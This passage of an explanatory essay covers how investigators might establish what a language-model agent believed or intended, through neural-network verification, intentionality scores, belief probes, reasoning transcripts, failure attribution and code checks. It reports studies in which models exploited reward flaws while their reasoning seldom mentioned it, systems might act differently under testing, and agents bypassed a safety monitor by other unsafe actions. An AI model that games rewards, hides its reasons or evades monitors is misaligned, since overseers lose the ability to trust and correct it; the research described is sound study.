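| Reading a BDI agent's memory | Explicit beliefs and goals | Notes and plans in ordinary language, which may not be what drives the actions |
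| Causal definitions of intention | The agent's beliefs and utilities | Neither, though Ward and colleagues' behavioural test needs only the ability to rerun the agent |
| Proofs in modal logic | Premises about knowledge and intention | Whatever the other methods can establish |

The intention quotient carries over best to language-model agents. The highest and lowest possible probabilities of damage depend only on the surroundings, so a model checker can calculate them without examining the agent. The investigator then estimates the agent's own probability by running it many times, which is slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes a simulation in which 20 runs took about 2 seconds, but 8,917 seconds after one agent was given a language model. At that speed, estimating a crash probability of about 1 per cent to within 0.2 percentage points would take roughly 9,500 runs,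 or 49 days on one machine.

The example with three routes and a fence is also easy to model, whereas nobody can list the states of the world for an agent that sends emails and browses the web. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing what such agents may do. None of those studies applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that take hundreds of actions.

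### Neural-network verification in 2026

Judson and colleagues hoped to extend soid to neural networks by connecting it to existing verifiers. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the range. This is the same task as answering a "would" query. The networks that verifiers can handle are small, as the benchmarks in the field's annual competition show. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe these among others:

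| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays safe from every state in a bounded space |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its classification |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its classification |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | The output stays close to that of a simple formula |
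| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing some or all of the pixels slightly does not change the classification |

The benchmark's vision transformers, which are the same type of network as language models, had to be cut down to two or three layers to be verifiable at all. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, has about 20 billion parameters, more than 250,000 times as many as these reduced transformers.

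Like the networks, the properties are limited. Most concern small changes to an input, while an investigator wants to change facts, such as where the fence is. The taxiing benchmark suggests a way to do this. It joins the controller to a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position and heading, so the tools can vary the position instead of thousands of pixels. An investigator could use the same arrangement to ask what a camera-guided car would have done had the other car been farther away, though the answer would be only as reliable as the generated images.

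Transformers are hard to verify because of attention, the operation by which each word's effect on the result depends on all the other words. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reports that exact methods such as SMT solving work on small instances but do not scale to ordinary attention. Most tools instead calculate bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true output, which can produce false alarms. Suppose a network keeps its classification as long as *a* − *b* is positive, and for every input *x* between 0 and 1, *a* is *x* and *b* is *x* − 0.1. The difference is always 0.1. But a tool that bounds *a* and *b* separately finds only that *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* between −0.1 and 0.9. These bounds allow a difference as low as −0.9, so the proof fails.

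Tighter bounds allow verifiers to prove more. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solve one step of the attention calculation exactly. On a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of images with a proof from 20 to 78 per cent at one size of perturbation. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) verified classifiers of up to six layers that judge whether a review is positive. Their slower method could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method, but on one set of reviews the average time for the six-layer network rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. Each proof covered only changes to the numbers that represent a single word, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted range may contain few real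 words.

Hilbert argues that nobody can certify a model's behaviour by testing it on every input, because a full-length prompt for GPT-4 had about 10^640,000 possibilities. A proof can still cover that many inputs if they fall into a few cases. The solver covered the toy driving program's endless possible inputs because they fell into three cases, but a language model's calculations do not fall into a few cases. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless predicts that progress in calculating bounds will make it feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) recommends instead relating transformers to simpler, well-understood models of computation and reasoning about those.

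Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Despite this penalty, it recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from an early prototype. The organisers want to require tools to supply proofs that another program can check. Storm's certificates make this kind of check possible for Markov decision processes. A court would need such proofs before relying on a verifier's result.

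### Language models that write models and proofs

Much of the cost of formal methods is experts' time, which language models are reducing. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, is a "vibe-coded" verifier, meaning its developers had AI write the code from instructions in ordinary language. It solved 3,108 problems, compared with the winner's 3,164, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

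Language models can get the meaning wrong when they translate a person's wishes into logic. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, turned descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The results were grammatical 96 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 25 per cent of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34 per cent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but someone still has to check the meaning. For example, a model might translate the rule "the robot needs permission before it crosses private land" as "the robot crosses private land and has permission at some point". A robot that gets permission only afterwards would satisfy this version. A proof checker would not catch the mistake, because it checks the proof and not whether the rule was translated correctly.

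### Scores for intentional behaviour

Some researchers have proposed measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional agent, without opening it up. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test with five dimensions. Evaluators score each from 0 to 4:

- **Purpose:** does the behaviour serve a stable objective?
- **Foresight:** does the system anticipate consequences?
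- **Volition:** does it start tasks that nobody asked for?
- **Temporal commitment:** does it keep to a plan over time and after interruptions?
- **Coherence:** do its steps and explanations fit together?

The average determines one of five levels, with thresholds at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. Evaluators would test systems with planning problems, tasks that require several tools, and disruptions in the middle of a task. Higher levels would call for more human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tested any real system. Their one example is an imaginary contract-drafting assistant, which they place at about 3.0, the bottom of level 3. Scoring it one point lower on any dimension would reduce its average to 2.8 and move it to level 2, so agreement between evaluators would matter a great deal. They list this agreement as an unsolved problem, along with the risk that systems behave differently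 during testing.

The test is meant for deciding how closely to supervise a system, and it would not help much after an accident. The courier and the vandal could both score highly on every dimension, because the test measures how purposeful a system is, whatever its purpose. The average can also hide a system's level of foresight, which a court most needs to know because foresight separates knowledge from negligence. A system with no foresight and full marks for everything else scores 3.2, about the same as one that does fairly well on all five dimensions. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest limiting a system's planning to reduce its foresight where necessary. That would lower its score, but it could also make the system more careless.

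*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how well a model pursues a particular goal by comparing what it achieves on a task with what its abilities would allow. It estimates those abilities from the model's performance on parts of the task. This comparison addresses the intention quotient's weakness with clumsy agents, such as the badly trained vandal robot. If tests showed that the vandal could not have done better, an investigator could conclude that it had tried as hard as it could to break the fence. But the method measures effort towards a goal that the researchers have set. And if the ability tests miss a skill that a clumsy agent lacks, the agent can still look as if it did not try hard.

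### Looking for beliefs inside the network

The misread speed limit showed why an investigator needs to know what an agent believed. A language model has no list of beliefs, but its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, may contain the same information. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small program they train to predict a fact from the activations.

A successful probe does not prove that the model has a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria for counting a representation as a belief: it should be accurate, be coherent, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model.

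Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B on mazes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. The researchers calculated the best moves and compared the model's choices with them, much as Cano Córdoba and colleagues do. The model chose a best move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest mazes and 79 per cent in the largest.

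The model also showed a preference that nobody had given it. When the researchers put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games. As with the CoinRun agent, an investigator who relied on the stated objective would have been misled.

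The group then trained probes to predict what was in each square of the maze. The better type was about 70 per cent accurate, with a maximum of 76 per cent, and usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their real positions. A simpler type was only 39 per cent accurate on the mazes where the better one did best. The information is therefore hard to extract, and a powerful probe may be computing part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

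Next, the researchers treated the decoded maze as the model's belief and worked out the best moves in it. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the decoded one. An investigator could use such a result in an agent's defence, because it suggests that the agent was pursuing the right goal with a wrong map. However, there are only four possible moves, so some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also matched the real maze more often (87 per cent) than the decoded one (83 per cent).

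The criterion of use is the hardest to meet. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a maze in which the model or the goal was in a different place, to see whether the model would change its move. Replacing the activations in one layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. Replacing them had an effect only when it was done in all layers at once, at certain other positions in the text. The researchers therefore leave open whether the decoded map causes the behaviour. A lawyer for the farmer could object that the probe had found information the model contained but did not use.

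### Written reasoning as testimony

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to give investigators the direct evidence of beliefs and intentions that they have always lacked. If the courier's transcript reads "the shortcut is fastest, and the fence is not my problem", it appears to show that the courier was reckless.

Cranefield and Oren point out that an "account" can be a financial record that an auditor checks against fixed standards, or a story that a politician tells to justify what was done. An agent's transcript contains both kinds. The surrounding software records the inputs and tool calls, which an investigator can audit. The model generates the reasoning text itself, so that text is closer to a witness's statement.

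Researchers at Anthropic tested how often such statements are complete in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. In another experiment, they trained models in settings with a flaw that the models could exploit to earn rewards. The models learned to exploit it almost every time, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned this in less than 2 per cent of cases.

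These models are no longer current, and the rates for newer ones may differ. It is also harder to carry out a plan with many steps without writing anything down than to use a hint in a multiple-choice question without thinking about it. But the result shows that if the transcript never mentions the fence, that is only weak evidence that the fence didn't influence the choice.

A transcript that does state a harmful plan is stronger evidence, especially if the later tool calls follow the plan. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes, the model's probability for its chosen move approached 1 once it had finished reasoning, so the choice was settled by then. This does not show which of the written reasons, if any, determined the choice.

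An investigator can test the agent's stated reason against other evidence, as lawyers do with a witness's statement. If the transcript gives speed as the reason for taking the shortcut, she can move the fence to the road, as in the comparison of the courier and the vandal. She can then make the road faster and see whether the agent switches. Since the model's output is partly random, she has to repeat each version many times. With soid, the investigator had to think of every question herself, and the written reason makes this easier by giving her a hypothesis to test.

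### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Companies often combine several language-model agents, for example one that plans, one that searches and one that checks the results. When the system fails, an investigator first has to find the point where it went wrong, in logs that may run to hundreds of pages. Researchers are trying to automate this step.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected records of 220 failed tasks from three agent systems. Experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Language models then tried to identify both. The table gives the results for an agent that could search the records and had the correct answer to the original task.

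| What the searching agent had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Only what each component had written | 54% | 17% |
| The full record, including instructions and inputs | 66% | 30% |
| The full record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

A company that keeps only its agents' outputs therefore makes the decisive step much harder to find. Even with everything available, the search missed that step two times out of three. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports, for an earlier set of failures, that every method it compared was much worse at finding the decisive step than at finding the responsible agent.

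Part of the difficulty is that "decisive" has no agreed meaning. Suppose a search agent invents a fact, and the agent responsible for checking it misses the error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error caused the failure, which points to the search agent. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable and blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed to do its job. The checker resembles Jiang and Naumov's second factory, which could have saved the fish after seeing what the first had done.

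*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single cause. Three experts marked every faulty step in 289 logs without being told what a correct approach would look like. They disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For instance, one expert might expect the system to search the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with writing code first. The researchers found that language models did much better when they could propose several answers, and attribute earlier poor results to tests that accepted only one.

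An accident investigator would find a ranked list of suspicious steps more useful than a single answer, because they could rerun the system from each step. None of these benchmarks concerns intention. They contain tasks that agents failed at, whereas an agent that sets out to cause harm may complete its task perfectly.

### Sampling the model and proving the parts around it

On one view, statistics are all that an investigator can hope for. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, hold that existing verification techniques do not readily apply to language models, because their inputs and outputs are so large, they generate text at random and the harmful outputs may be very rare. They instead calculate limits on the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. If *n* independent replies are all harmless, a standard formula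 gives an upper limit:

```
highest plausible probability = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)
```

Here α is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 harmless replies and an α of 0.01, the limit is 0.53 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent would take about 53,000 harmless replies.

The lower limit on the probability of harm can be proven. A language model gives each possible next word (or part of a word) a probability, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the investigator finds two harmful replies with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, the total probability of harm is at least 0.003. Nazeri and colleagues speed up the search by steering the model towards harmful replies, and the result remains valid. In soid's terms, this gives a proven answer to a "might" query, along with a probability, while a "would" query gets only a statistical answer. The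 method requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its text, and a person or program has to decide which replies are harmful.

Both limits apply to a single prompt, so if the investigator moves the fence, she has to start again. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that the steps within a run depend on one another, so a run of 100 steps does not count as 100 independent samples. It also warns that the old figures no longer apply if the company updates the model, so a company would have to preserve the version that was running when the harm occurred.

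The other view is that engineers can restore proof for the parts of the system that are not language models. BDI researchers would put a verified agent in charge of the important decisions. A more modest design leaves the decisions to the language model but checks them with ordinary code:

```
route = the language model's choice
if route crosses private land and there is no approval:  refuse
else:                                                    go
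```

An investigator can treat the model's choice as an unknown, as she treated the turn signal in the toy driving program. A solver then proves that this code never sends the robot across private land without approval, whatever the model writes. Dantas and colleagues describe several systems built on this idea. One of them, Agent-C, uses an SMT solver while the model writes a tool call, so the finished call must obey rules such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 84 to 100 per cent, and the model completed slightly more tasks.

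Such a proof covers only the actions that pass through the check. In another study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to act. A robot whose route is not approved might look for a different tool that moves the wheels. If the checker is also a language model, particularly the same one the agent uses, both may fail at the same time for the same reason.

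Checking the code around the model can prove what the robot was able to do, but only experiments on the model can suggest what it was trying to do. If the farmer sues the robot's makers, the robot's abilities may matter more than its intentions. Dantas and colleagues cite a tool that checks the fixed workflows in which companies place their agents. It takes under a second for workflows of up to 5,000 steps. Of 18 workflows, 55 per cent failed a requirement for human approval. Because people designed those workflows, a court could hold the designers to account for the missing approval without deciding what any language model intended.
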